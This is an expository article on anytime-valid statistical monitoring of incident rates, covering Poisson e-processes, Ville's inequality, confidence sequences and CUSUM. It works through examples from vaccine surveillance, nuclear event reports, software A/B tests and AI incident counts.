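# Anytime-valid monitoring of incident rates when reports arrive late, are revised, or follow changing rules

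## Counting harmful events while they accumulate

Incident monitoring means keeping a running count of harmful events, such as side effects of a vaccine, failures of safety equipment or injuries involving an AI system, to notice when they become too frequent. The people who keep the count seldom have a natural date on which to judge it, because reports arrive week by week and a regulator who sees a bad run in week four will not want to wait until week ten to act. Statisticians call a method anytime-valid when its guarantee against false alarms holds however often someone looks at the data and whenever they decide to stop. Most of the theory behind such methods assumes that a count is complete and correct once entered. Counts of real incidents often are not, because reports come in late, the people who filed them withdraw or correct some of them, and the rules on what to report change.

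Vaccine safety researchers routinely check their data at short intervals. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink takes in automated weekly data from electronic health records, according to *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015). Of the 18 studies of this kind in the review *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, 55.6% tested weekly and 27.8% monthly. Speed matters because a vaccine on general release reaches more people every week, whereas a slight delay in spotting a side effect in a clinical trial affects only the participants. Software companies face a milder version of the problem when they track crash reports and support calls after a product change, since an observation window fixed in advance may turn out too short or too long. Lindon and Kallus (2024) had this setting in mind in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes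 for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*.

### Events, exposure and rates

Here, an event is one occurrence of harm that meets a written definition. Exposure is the amount of use in which events could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The event rate is the expected number of events per unit of time or use. A monitor compares it with a limit rate, the highest rate allowed under the null hypothesis, which is the default claim that nothing is wrong.

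An incident count is a poor measure of danger without data on exposure. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use. A service that doubles its users while the risk per conversation stays the same will have about twice as many incidents. Whether that should set off an alarm depends on how the regulator wrote the limit. A weekly limit caps total harm, while a limit per million conversations caps the product's risk per conversation and allows more incidents per week as use grows.

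### The Poisson model

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson process, here in the version whose rate may vary over time. Write λ(s) for the event rate at time s and Λ(t) for the rate accumulated from the start up to time t, that is, the area under λ. Two properties define the process:

- counts in periods that do not overlap are independent of one another;
- the count in any period follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the rate accumulated over that period.

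The chance of exactly k events by time t is therefore e^(−Λ(t)) · Λ(t)^k / k!. The rate is λ(s) = r · x(s), where r is the rate per conversation and x(s), the exposure, is the number of conversations per week at time s. The model still holds if use rises on weekdays or grows over a year, as long as the monitor can calculate Λ(t), the expected count, at the limit rate. For drugs and vaccines, Kulldorff and Silva base the expected count on how many people have started the drug and on those people's baseline risk, adjusted for age, gender and other characteristics.

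The Poisson model is plausible when there are very many separate opportunities for harm, each is very unlikely to go wrong, and one mishap does not make the next more likely. Millions of unrelated conversations or car journeys roughly fit this description. The model fails when one cause produces several events, as a faulty software update might, or when an unknown common factor raises or lowers the rate for weeks at a time, so that the counts in separate weeks rise and fall together. Such clustering makes the counts vary more widely around their mean, and a test based on the Poisson distribution will register the extra variation as a rise in the rate.

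### A limit of 0.5 incidents a week

Suppose a regulator has set a limit of 0.5 serious incidents a week for a service whose use stays level. At that rate, 5 incidents would be expected in ten weeks. The regulator is worried about a doubled rate of one incident a week, or 10 in ten weeks. It will accept a false-alarm probability of 5%, meaning a 5% chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm if the null hypothesis is true.

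If the regulator waits ten weeks and tests once, the alarm threshold is ten incidents. With a mean of 5, the probability of nine or more is 6.8%, above the 5% limit, and the probability of ten or more is 3.2%. (Counts are whole numbers, so no threshold gives exactly 5%.) If the rate has doubled, an average of five extra incidents occur during the wait, and the count reaches ten with a probability of only 54%.

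The chance of a false alarm depends on both assumptions in the set-up. If the regulator had written the limit per conversation, at a level equal to 0.5 incidents a week for the original traffic, and use doubled after week five, the expected count at the limit would be 7.5. A regulator who overlooked this and kept the alarm at ten would have a 22% chance of raising a false alarm. If use stays level but incidents always come in pairs, with one pair every four weeks on average, the mean is still 5 in ten weeks, but the chance of ten or more incidents rises from 3.2% to 10.9%.

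### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

Suppose the regulator now applies an ordinary 5% test to the running total every week, raising an alarm whenever a total at least that large would have a probability of at most 5% at the limit rate. The table shows this rule over ten weeks in which the true rate equals the limit, so every alarm is false.

| Week | Expected total | Alarm at | Chance of reaching that total at this look | Chance of at least one false alarm so far |
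|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 7 | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| 7 | 3.5 | 8 | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 9 | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 10 | 3.2% | 8.9% |

Each weekly look has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm exceeds 5% by week five. The risks do not simply add up, because successive totals share most of their incidents, but each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Recalculating at every incident instead of every week raises a regulator's chance of a false alarm within the same ten weeks to 18.6%. On that schedule, a single incident in the first 17 hours counts as "significant", and so do two in just under five days.

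Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated this inflation for a comparison of two treatments with normally distributed outcomes. Testing at the 5% level gives a 19% chance of a false positive with ten looks, 25% with twenty and 53% with a thousand. For weekly incident counts, the chance at ten looks is lower, because whole-number thresholds leave part of the 5% unused each time. This advantage is accidental and does not last. If the true rate equals the limit, the gap between the count and its expected value, measured in standard deviations, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. With unlimited data, the false-alarm probability of the ordinary test therefore reaches 100%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) both use this result to argue against stopping at the first significant result. The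 second work adds that such a stopping rule is rarely disclosed with a published result, and that readers can hardly detect it from the data alone.

Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, used real records to study 93 health outcomes, such as contusion of toe, that nobody believes the 2009 swine flu vaccine causes, so any signal would be false. They tested monthly for nine months, with an average of only 8.5 cases per outcome by the end. When they compared vaccinated people with rates from the year before, ordinary tests gave false signals for 28.0% of outcomes. Correcting for bias in the comparison reduced this to 10.8%, and also adjusting for repeated testing reduced it to 5.4%. Repeated testing therefore roughly doubled the false signals, but the biased baseline had a larger effect. With a second design,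 which compared each vaccinated person with the same person at other times, neither correction made much difference.

Methods that correct for repeated looking have existed for decades, but most require a plan made in advance. Pocock showed that someone who commits beforehand to ten looks can keep the overall significance level at 5% by testing at roughly 1% each time. Vaccine monitors mostly use the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which permits continuous looking but needs a maximum length. Kulldorff and Silva tabulate the regulator's case, in which the test ends at 5 expected events and the true rate is doubled. The test raises an alarm 44.7% of the time, against 54% for the single test in week ten, and when it does, it takes a little over four weeks on average. Allowing no alarm before the third event raises the probability to 50.7% and hardly changes the average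 time. This is a reasonable trade-off for a regulator who knows when the monitoring will end. A regulator who does not know can use e-processes, which are running statistics that need no fixed end.

### Four dates for one event

All the calculations so far assume that the regulator knows, at the end of week four, how many incidents happened in weeks one to four. In practice, an incident has four dates: when it happened, when someone detected it, when someone reported it, and when someone last changed its record.

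According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for April 21, 2026* (2026), the radiation safety officer of a lime company in Michigan tried on November 4, 2025 to close the shutter of a kiln gauge containing radioactive cobalt, and saw no confirmation that it had closed. The company reported a failure of safety equipment 38 days later, on December 12. It retracted the report on April 20, 2026, saying the fault did not meet the reporting criteria. A count by date of occurrence would therefore have included this case in the total for early November only from mid-December until the retraction. The date of the failure is also uncertain, because the shutter normally stands open and could have stuck well before anyone tried to close it. The record gives a single "event date" for both the failure and its discovery.

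Many databases hold only some of the four dates. The US Food and Drug Administration's *cosmeticevent reference*, which lists the data fields for reports of harm from cosmetics, includes dates for the start of the event and for the first and latest receipt of the report, but none for detection. The last of the four dates can also come very late. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 11, 2026* (2026) includes an event from April 2025 that was reported in May 2025 and whose record changed again on June 10, 2026. AI incident databases typically file an incident under the date of the report, which can trail the event by days or months, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

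Three separate problems follow for a monitor:

- Reporting delay is the time between an event and its entry in the data, as when a diner falls ill on Saturday and the health office hears of it the following Thursday.
- A revision is a later change to a report already entered, as when a shop logs a theft and strikes it out after the missing box turns up in the storeroom.
- A threshold change is a change in the severity or definition that an event must meet to be reported, as when a school that used to log only injuries needing a doctor starts to log every visit to the nurse.

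The usual sequential tests do not allow for late reports, revisions or rule changes. They rely on what Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, call the "anchoring" assumption, which is that the data used in earlier tests stay the same and new data are only added over time. Late reports and revisions break this assumption because they change a past week's total after the regulator has used it. A change in the reporting threshold can mislead even if every past entry stays the same. If a new rule doubles the number of incidents that companies must report, a service running exactly at its limit will produce one report a week, the same as a service that has become twice as dangerous under the old rule.

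## What e-processes and confidence sequences guarantee

Suppose for now that the regulator counts every incident the moment it happens and never revises the count. An e-process turns this count into a running score that has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals for the incident rate that, with a probability of at least 95%, all contain the true rate. Both guarantees rest on an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939.

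### A bet against the limit

An e-process is easiest to understand as the winnings in an imaginary game. The regulator starts with one dollar and bets each week that the service's incident rate is above its limit. If the true rate equals the limit, the game is fair, meaning that each bet returns its stake on average. Large winnings are unlikely in a fair game, so they count as evidence that the rate is above the limit.

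One such bet pays 2^N · e^(−0.5) dollars for each dollar staked, where N is the number of incidents in the week. A week without incidents turns the dollar into 61 cents. One incident turns it into $1.21, two into $2.43 and three into $4.85. At 0.5 incidents a week, these four outcomes have probabilities of about 61%, 30%, 8% and 1%, and the average payoff over all possible counts is exactly $1. If the rate has doubled, the average payoff is $1.65.

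The payoff of this bet is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026, *E-values as statistical evidence*). Each week the regulator stakes all the capital it has left from the week before, so its capital is the product of the weekly payoffs so far. *The Safe Logrank Test* (Ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) calls such a running product a test martingale if each new factor has an expected value of exactly 1, given everything that came before. If that expected value is at most 1, the product is a test supermartingale. The regulator may change its bet from week to week in response to earlier results, provided it fixes each bet before seeing the outcome.

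An e-process is a running statistic that is an e-value at every stopping time, which is a time chosen by a rule that uses only information available so far. Test martingales have this property because of the optional stopping theorem, under which nobody can make a fair game favorable by choosing when to quit. The rule may be erratic, and the regulator need not know it in advance. Ter Schure and colleagues include the rule "stop when your boss tells you to", as long as the boss has no information about the future.

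Chugg and colleagues warn that a series of e-values is not automatically an e-process. Suppose the regulator bets a new dollar each week instead of reinvesting, and reports only the payoff from the week in which it stops. Each weekly payoff averages $1. But if the regulator stops in the first week with two or more incidents, or in week ten if no earlier week had that many, the reported payoff averages $2.11 at the limit rate. Reinvesting removes this advantage because losses from earlier weeks stay in the total.

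### Ville's inequality

Let E be an e-process and α the false-alarm probability that the regulator will accept. Ville's inequality says that, if the null hypothesis is true,

P(E reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α.

For a false-alarm probability of 5%, the alarm line is therefore 1/0.05 = 20. A regulator that starts with one dollar has at most one chance in 20 of ever holding $20, however long it keeps betting.

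The proof takes a few lines. Let T be the first moment at which the capital reaches 1/α, and let the regulator stop betting at that moment and keep its money. Now pick any week n. By then the regulator has either stopped at T or is still playing. Its expected capital is at most 1 in total, because no bet has a positive expected gain and money that is not at stake does not grow. If the alarm has gone off by week n, the capital is at least 1/α. If it has not, the capital is at least zero. Hence

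1 ≥ expected capital ≥ (1/α) · P(T ≤ n),

and so P(T ≤ n) ≤ α. Since this holds for every n, it holds without any time limit.

For a single date, the same argument is Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with an average of 1 can be 20 or more at most 5% of the time. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes Ville's inequality as the version of Markov's that holds at all times simultaneously. The proof does not depend on how often the regulator looks, so weekly and hourly monitoring can use the same alarm line.

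### The e-process for Poisson counts

For incident counts, a suitable bet comes from the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under an alternative divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. Let N be the number of incidents so far and Λ the number expected at the limit rate. Take as the alternative that the true rate is always e^θ times the limit. N then has a Poisson distribution with mean e^θ · Λ instead of Λ, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

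[e^(−e^θ · Λ) · (e^θ · Λ)^N / N!] ÷ [e^(−Λ) · Λ^N / N!] = exp(θN − (e^θ − 1)Λ).

This is a fair bet because, for a Poisson count N with mean Λ, the expected value of e^(θN) is exp((e^θ − 1)Λ), which the second term cancels. Counts in separate periods are independent, so the same calculation applies to each new period whatever happened before, and the ratio is a test martingale. Lindon and Kallus prove this in continuous time, starting from the dates of all the events. The dates cancel out of the ratio because the alternative raises the rate by the same factor throughout. The regulator therefore needs only N and Λ, even when the allowed weekly count changes with use of the service.

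For a doubled rate, e^θ = 2 and the e-process is 2^N · e^(−Λ). Each incident doubles its value, and every 1.4 weeks without an incident halves it. With 12 incidents by week ten, when 5 are expected at the limit, the value is 4,096 × 0.00674 = 27.6, which is above 20, so the regulator raises the alarm. With 11 incidents, the value would be 13.8, which is below 20.

The null hypothesis says that the rate does not exceed the limit, so an e-process has to be fair or unfavorable at the limit and at every lower rate. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) states this formally by requiring that, for each possibility the null hypothesis allows, the e-process never rises above some martingale that starts at 1. The bet on a doubled rate meets this requirement because a safer service produces fewer incidents, which lowers the average payoff.

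### When the size of the increase is unknown

Because the regulator chose to bet on a doubled rate, the capital tends to grow only if the true rate is more than 1.44 times the limit. It still grows quickly if the true rate is three times the limit, but at 1.4 times the limit it tends to shrink by about 1.5% a week, and the regulator may never notice the excess.

It would be convenient to wait for the data and then choose the alternative that fits them best. With 12 incidents against 5 expected, that is a rate of 2.4 times the limit, for which the likelihood ratio is 33.3. But a bet chosen after the outcome is not fair. The expected value of this maximized ratio under the null hypothesis is infinite, so it is not an e-value and the line at 20 does not apply to it. (MaxSPRT uses the maximized ratio, and for that reason needs its own table of thresholds.)

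Lindon and Kallus instead spread the initial dollar over all possible multiples of the limit rate in advance. An average of fair bets is again a fair bet. They weight the multiples by a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/φ, where φ is a number that the user picks beforehand, and a large φ concentrates the money on rates close to the limit. The weighted average has the closed form

M(N, Λ; φ) = φ^φ / (φ + Λ)^(φ + N) · Γ(φ + N)/Γ(φ) · e^Λ,

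where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With φ = 1 this reduces to N! · e^Λ / (1 + Λ)^(N + 1). For 12 incidents against 5 expected it comes to about 5.4, well short of 20, and φ = 5 would give 4.0. The mixture is weaker here than the bet on a doubled rate because much of the money went on other multiples. With φ = 1, 63% of it backs rates below the limit.

The table shows the lowest total at which each method raises an alarm for too many incidents. Only the ordinary weekly test has a false-alarm probability that rises above 5% by week five.

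| Week | Expected total | Ordinary weekly test | Bet on a doubled rate | Gamma mixture, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 8 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

In return for its higher thresholds, the mixture will eventually detect any lasting difference. Lindon and Kallus show that if the true rate settles to a long-run average r, and the limit to a long-run average r₀, then the logarithm of the mixture divided by time approaches

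r · log(r/r₀) − (r − r₀).

This growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Poisson distributions, a standard measure of how easy it is to tell them apart. It is positive whenever r differs from r₀, so the mixture eventually crosses any alarm line with probability 1. The result also holds when the rate fluctuates, even though each bet in the mixture is designed for a rate that stays at a constant multiple of the limit.

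For the doubled rate, the formula gives log 2 − 0.5 = 0.193 a week, and the capital takes about 16 weeks to grow twentyfold. At 1.4 times the limit, growth is only 0.036 a week and the same increase takes about 84 weeks, not counting the slow start while the badly placed bets lose their capital. The mixture can also grow when the rate is below the limit. With φ = 1, it passes 20 after nine and a half weeks without an incident, so a regulator has to check whether the count is above or below the limit before calling a high value an alarm.

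### Confidence sequences

An alarm says that the rate is too high but not by how much. For that, the regulator needs an interval. An ordinary 95% confidence interval suffers from repeated looking just as an ordinary test does, because its guarantee holds only at one date fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C(t) with the property that

P(the true value lies in C(t) at every time t) ≥ 95%.

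*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains how to build a confidence sequence from e-processes. The analyst runs a separate e-process against each candidate value and keeps the values whose e-process is still below 20. The true value drops out only if its e-process reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to 5%. For the Poisson case, Lindon and Kallus apply this to the gamma mixture, so C(t) contains every expected count L for which M(N, L; φ) is at most 20. These values always form a single interval, and the analyst can compute its ends numerically.

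With 12 incidents in ten weeks and φ = 1, the confidence sequence for the expected count runs from about 4.0 to 25.7, or 0.40 to 2.57 incidents a week. The ordinary interval runs from roughly 6.2 to 21.0, or 0.62 to 2.10 a week. The confidence sequence is about one and a half times as wide. It includes the limit of 5 expected incidents, which is consistent with the mixture's value of 5.4, while the ordinary interval excludes that limit.

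Lindon and Kallus illustrate the method with a simulated process whose highest rate is about 400 times its lowest. Their intervals for the accumulated rate contained the true value at all times in that run, which shows that the intervals stay usable when the rate is far from constant. The coverage probability itself comes from the theorem, since one run cannot establish it.

The reciprocal of the same e-process, capped at 1, is a p-value that stays valid under continuous monitoring. For the bet on a doubled rate, this p-value is 1/27.6, or 0.036. An ordinary one-sided test of 12 incidents against 5 expected would give 0.005.

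### The price of being free to stop

If the rate has doubled and the regulator updates the e-process continuously, the e-process that bets on a doubled rate has a 39% chance of raising an alarm within the first ten weeks. The chance is 54% for the single test in week ten and 44.7% for MaxSPRT with the same ten-week maximum. The e-process does worse because its 5% limit on false alarms has to cover an unlimited future, and its false-alarm probability in the first ten weeks is only 1.6%.

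De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, work out where the rest goes. For an alarm line b and any fixed horizon, they split the initial capital of 1 into four parts:

1 = b · P(false alarm) + overshoot + decrease + remainder.

All four terms are averages under the null hypothesis. Overshoot is the amount by which the capital exceeds b when the alarm goes off. Decrease is what the player loses through bets that are worse than fair, which is zero for the regulator if the true rate equals the limit. The remainder is the capital in cases where no alarm has occurred. After ten weeks, the regulator's dollar splits into 31 cents for false alarms, 8 cents of overshoot and 61 cents of remainder. For a likelihood ratio, de la Peña and colleagues prove that the remainder equals the probability of no alarm when the alternative is true, so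 the regulator has a 61% chance of not detecting a doubled rate by week ten.

The remainder shrinks to zero if monitoring continues forever, but the overshoot does not. Each incident doubles the capital, so the capital is between 20 and 40 when it crosses the threshold of 20. This makes the chance of ever raising a false alarm about 4% rather than 5%. Lindon and Kallus state the Poisson bound as an equality, which is slightly too strong. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), equality holds for processes without jumps, such as Brownian motion, but an incident count changes only in jumps.

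A regulator can recover much of the lost power by committing to an end date. If it commits to stopping after ten weeks, it can lower the alarm threshold from 20 to 10 and still have a false-alarm probability of just over 4%. The chance of detecting a doubled rate then rises from 39% to 54%, which matches the single test, and detection usually comes earlier. But if the regulator kept monitoring past ten weeks with the lower threshold, its chance of a false alarm in the long run would be about 8%.

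Clinical trials offer more evidence on the loss of power, though for comparisons of treatments rather than incident counts. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and 20 equally spaced looks at the data. An e-process detected the treatment effect 72.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for a group sequential design, which spreads the permitted error over looks planned in advance. When they monitored continuously, the e-process detected the effect more often. This makes sense because each added look raises the thresholds of a group sequential design, whereas the e-process already allows for all possible looks. They recommend group sequential methods where the schedule is fixed, and e-values where unplanned or frequent looks are likely.

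In ERCIM News' *E-values* (2026), Yongxi Long and Erik van Zwet of Leiden University Medical Center report simulations based on a broader sample of more than 20,000 randomized trials. To find as many significant results as the conventional test, trials using e-processes needed a planned sample size about 1.8 times the original. Because some trials could stop early, the average number of patients needed was about 1.5 times the original. They estimate that 44% of the treatments had effects close to zero. Trials of such treatments seldom have a reason to stop early. An incident monitor has no planned sample size, so the equivalent for a regulator is additional weeks of waiting.

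### Comparing two streams

Often there is no agreed limit, and the question is whether a new version of a product causes more incidents than the old one. Software companies study this with A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to one of the two versions. If the groups are equally large and the versions equally safe, the next incident is equally likely to come from either group, however much the overall rate fluctuates. Lindon and Malek used this fact to build a sequential test in *Anytime-valid inference for multinomial count data* (2022), treating each new event as a coin toss.

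Lindon and Kallus test the same hypothesis differently. If the two groups share an expected count L, the product of their gamma mixtures, M(N_A, L; φ) · M(N_B, L; φ), is the capital in a fair game. The true L is unknown, so they use the value that minimizes the product, which is the average of the two observed counts. This minimum never exceeds the capital at the true L, so it is an e-process.

This is a case of the more general method in *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2020). The method splits a dataset in two, uses one half to choose an alternative, and divides that alternative's likelihood on the other half by the highest likelihood that any member of the null hypothesis achieves there. If the null is true, this ratio is no larger than the one obtained by dividing by the true member's likelihood, and that second ratio has an expected value of at most 1. The test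 is therefore valid even for irregular models for which the distribution of the usual likelihood ratio is unknown. In the sequential version, earlier data take the place of the first half.

Evidence accumulates more slowly when the baseline is unknown. With φ = 1, the e-process of Lindon and Kallus has a value of 0.37 after 12 incidents in one group and 5 in the other, whereas 12 incidents against a known expectation of 5 gave 5.4. If the old version causes 0.5 incidents a week and the new one causes 1, the logarithm of the e-process grows by 0.085 a week in the long run, less than half as fast as with a known limit. At that rate, the e-process takes about 35 weeks to grow twentyfold. The delay may be worth accepting where the baseline is doubtful, as it was in the swine flu vaccine study.

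*Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2025) focuses mainly on comparing two streams. The coin-toss test has the same long-run growth rate as the newer method, but the newer method also produces confidence sequences for both rates and their difference, all valid simultaneously. A third option is to treat the difference between the two counts as approximately normal. Lindon and Kallus prove that growth is then slower, though the gap is small unless the rates are far apart. When one rate is ten times the other, growth is about 14% slower. The approximation can also raise false alarms early, while counts are low.

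Lindon and Kallus give an example from a large streaming company. Engineers had rewritten part of the playback code for Android phones and tablets and tested it on a randomly chosen group of devices. The new code had a bug that made playback crash, and customers in that group began to call the support line. Lindon and Kallus counted the calls classified as streaming problems in each group and tracked a 95% confidence sequence for the difference, along with a p-value valid at all times. The method detected a difference at the 5% level "almost immediately". Lindon and Kallus removed the timestamps to protect sensitive information, so it is unclear how many hours or calls that took. Because the increase in calls was dramatic, this one case is little evidence of how quickly the method would detect a modest increase. The method did work on real data, though, and the company now uses it to monitor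 all its active A/B tests.

The example also avoids almost all the difficulties of incident reporting. Lindon and Kallus counted calls rather than the crashes that led to them. A call enters the log when it happens, so there was no reporting delay.

When the groups differ in size, or when people drop out over time, the next incident may be more likely to come from one group even if the versions are equally safe. The anytime-valid logrank test of ter Schure and colleagues therefore recalculates the odds at each event from the number of people still at risk in each group. Suppose 1,000 people use the new version and 3,000 use the old one. The probability that the next incident comes from the new version is 25% if the versions are equally safe, and 40% if the new version doubles the risk. An incident under the new version therefore multiplies the e-process by 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and one under the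 old version multiplies it by 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. If the versions are equally safe, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1, as it should be. The test uses only the order of events and makes no assumption about how the underlying risk changes over time.

### From Ville to the e-value

Ville introduced the test martingale, which he called a "martingale", in 1939 while studying randomness. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, he proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy's capital grows to infinity if the event happens. In 1945, Abraham Wald published his sequential probability ratio test, which tracks a likelihood ratio and can stop to accept the null hypothesis as well as to reject it. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967.

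John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, made the link with growth rates in 1956. He showed how a gambler who knows the true odds can make capital grow as fast as possible in the long run, and that the best achievable rate for repeated coin tosses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a doubled incident rate, the bet 2^N · e^(−Λ) is optimal in the same sense. These strands stayed largely separate for decades. According to Chugg and colleagues, statisticians began to study e-values as a subject in their own right only around 2020. The "e" stands for both evidence and expectation, according to the guest editors of ERCIM News.

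Software releases are now a major application of these methods. Michael Lindon of Netflix describes in ERCIM News how companies first send an update to a small random group of devices and withdraw it if performance gets worse. One such test may track hundreds of measurements, so a separate 5% guarantee for each would allow many false alarms overall. Companies therefore need a further correction, and e-values are also well suited to that.

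### What the guarantee leaves open

The odds that the service is too dangerous depend on how likely a doubled rate was to begin with, which the regulator has to specify, so a value of 27.6 does not mean they are 27.6 to 1. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang point out in *E-values* (2019) that, for two fully specified hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is also a Bayes factor, the number by which data multiply prior odds. If 1% of services like this one run at double the limit and the rest run exactly at it, 12 incidents raise the probability of a doubled rate from 1% to 22%. Starting from 10%, they raise it to 75%. When the null hypothesis covers many possible rates, a Bayes factor need not be an e-value, and the two can give different answers.

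A low e-value does not prove safety either. A player who never bets keeps one dollar whether or not the null hypothesis is true, and this constant 1 is a valid e-process. Chugg and colleagues use this case to show that a small e-value may reflect cautious betting rather than a true null hypothesis. A regulator who wants to reassure the public should instead look at the upper end of a confidence sequence, which in the incident example is 2.57 incidents a week, about five times the limit.

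The guarantee also depends on the model behind the bet being correct. In the earlier example, a service runs exactly at its limit but its incidents always come in pairs. Each pair multiplies the capital by four, so the game is no longer fair. After ten weeks the expected capital is $12.18 instead of $1. The chance of a false alarm in those ten weeks is 8.3%, which already exceeds the bound that Ville's inequality gives for all time. An error in Λ, such as overlooked growth in use, has a similar effect.

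The guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit how long a true alarm takes. If the rate doubles at the start and the regulator bets on exactly that, the alarm comes after nearly 17 weeks on average, when about 17 incidents have happened. It takes longer if the service was safe for a year before its rate rose, because the regulator's capital has by then shrunk to a tiny fraction of a dollar and has to recover first.

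## Exceeding a limit, and changing from a past level

A regulator may want to know whether a service has been above its limit since monitoring began, or whether its incident rate has recently gone up. The two questions can have opposite answers. If the limit is 0.5 incidents a week, a service that has caused 0.8 a week since its launch has always been above the limit, though its rate has never changed. A service that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 a week has doubled its rate and is still within the limit. An e-process that runs from the first week suits the first question because it uses all incidents since the start, but it is slow to detect a later rise.

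### How a good record delays the alarm

Suppose a service runs exactly at its limit for 200 weeks, with 100 incidents expected and 100 observed. The regulator's one-dollar bet on a doubled rate is then worth 2^100 · e^(−100) dollars. The natural logarithm of that factor is 69.3 − 100, or about −31, so the dollar has shrunk to about five trillionths of a cent.

If the rate now doubles, the logarithm rises by 2 log 2 − 1 = 0.386 for every incident expected at the limit. Climbing from −31 to log 20, or about 3, therefore takes about 87 expected incidents, or 174 weeks, during which about 174 incidents actually happen. A monitor that started on the day of the change would need about 16 weeks. Each week the service spends at its limit before the change adds roughly 0.8 weeks to the delay.

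Ville's inequality still holds, so the regulator is as safe from false alarms as before. But the bet's alternative is a rate that was double from the first week, and two hundred ordinary weeks are strong evidence against that.

### The CUSUM

One remedy is to count only recent incidents, such as those from the last four weeks. Satellites that look for gamma-ray bursts, which are short flashes of radiation from space, do this by comparing the number of photons in windows of several lengths with the number expected from the background. They can easily miss a burst that fits none of the windows. *Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the first four years of the Fermi satellite's burst monitor, 135 of 953 bursts set off the alarm on timescales that an earlier instrument's software had not covered.

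Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, of the 1950s avoids the choice of a window. Lucas adapted it to counts in 1985. For the regulator's bet on a doubled rate, the weekly update is

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + N · log 2 − 0.5),

where N is the number of incidents that week. Each incident adds 0.69 and each week subtracts 0.5, but the score never falls below zero, so a long safe period leaves no debt to work off. In betting terms, the regulator tops its capital up to one dollar whenever it has less. The score also equals the largest log likelihood ratio over all possible starting weeks for the increase. Ward and colleagues prove that for any fixed window there is a CUSUM that raises an alarm whenever the window does, at the same significance level, and it may catch other increases too.

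But topping up breaks the rules of the fair game. Because the regulator keeps adding money, its capital will eventually reach any line, even if the service never exceeds its limit. A CUSUM with a fixed line therefore has a 100% probability of eventually raising a false alarm.

### Average run length

CUSUM users use the average run length, the mean time until an alarm, instead of the false-alarm probability. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), a paper on monitoring failures after hospital treatment, distinguishes the "in control" run length, which should be long because the rate is normal, from the "out of control" run length, which should be short because the rate has risen.

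When a service has 0.5 incidents a week, a continuously updated CUSUM with an alarm threshold of 20 (a log score of 3) raises a false alarm after 137 weeks on average. If the rate doubles while the score is at zero, detection takes about 12 weeks. A regulator who can tolerate one false alarm in 20 years needs a threshold of about 132, which increases the detection time to about 21 weeks. These detection times are the same whether the service was safe for one year or ten before the change.

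Even with an average of 20 years before a false alarm, the chance of one is about 5% in the first year and 63% within 20 years, because false alarms occur at a nearly constant rate. This may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a closer look at the records, but if it leads to a ban, a regulator may prefer a bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

When the rates before and after the change are both known, the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average run length. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) cites this as a classical result. This advantage depends on guessing the size of the increase correctly. If the true rate rises to only 1.4 times the limit, the CUSUM designed for a doubled rate, with its line at 132, takes about 89 weeks on average to raise an alarm. Ward and colleagues solve this problem by running the CUSUM for every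 possible size of increase at once, which is equivalent to checking windows of every length. Their algorithm needs about half the computing of the usual set of windows.

### Starting a new bet every week

A computed line such as 132 requires a fully specified model of normal operation. Shin and colleagues wanted a guarantee that also holds when normal weeks differ from one another or when only part of their distribution is known. Their method starts a new e-process every week and adds up the values of all those now running. With a weekly payoff L, which for the bet on a doubled rate is 2^N · e^(−0.5), the sum follows the rule

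M(new) = L · (M(old) + 1).

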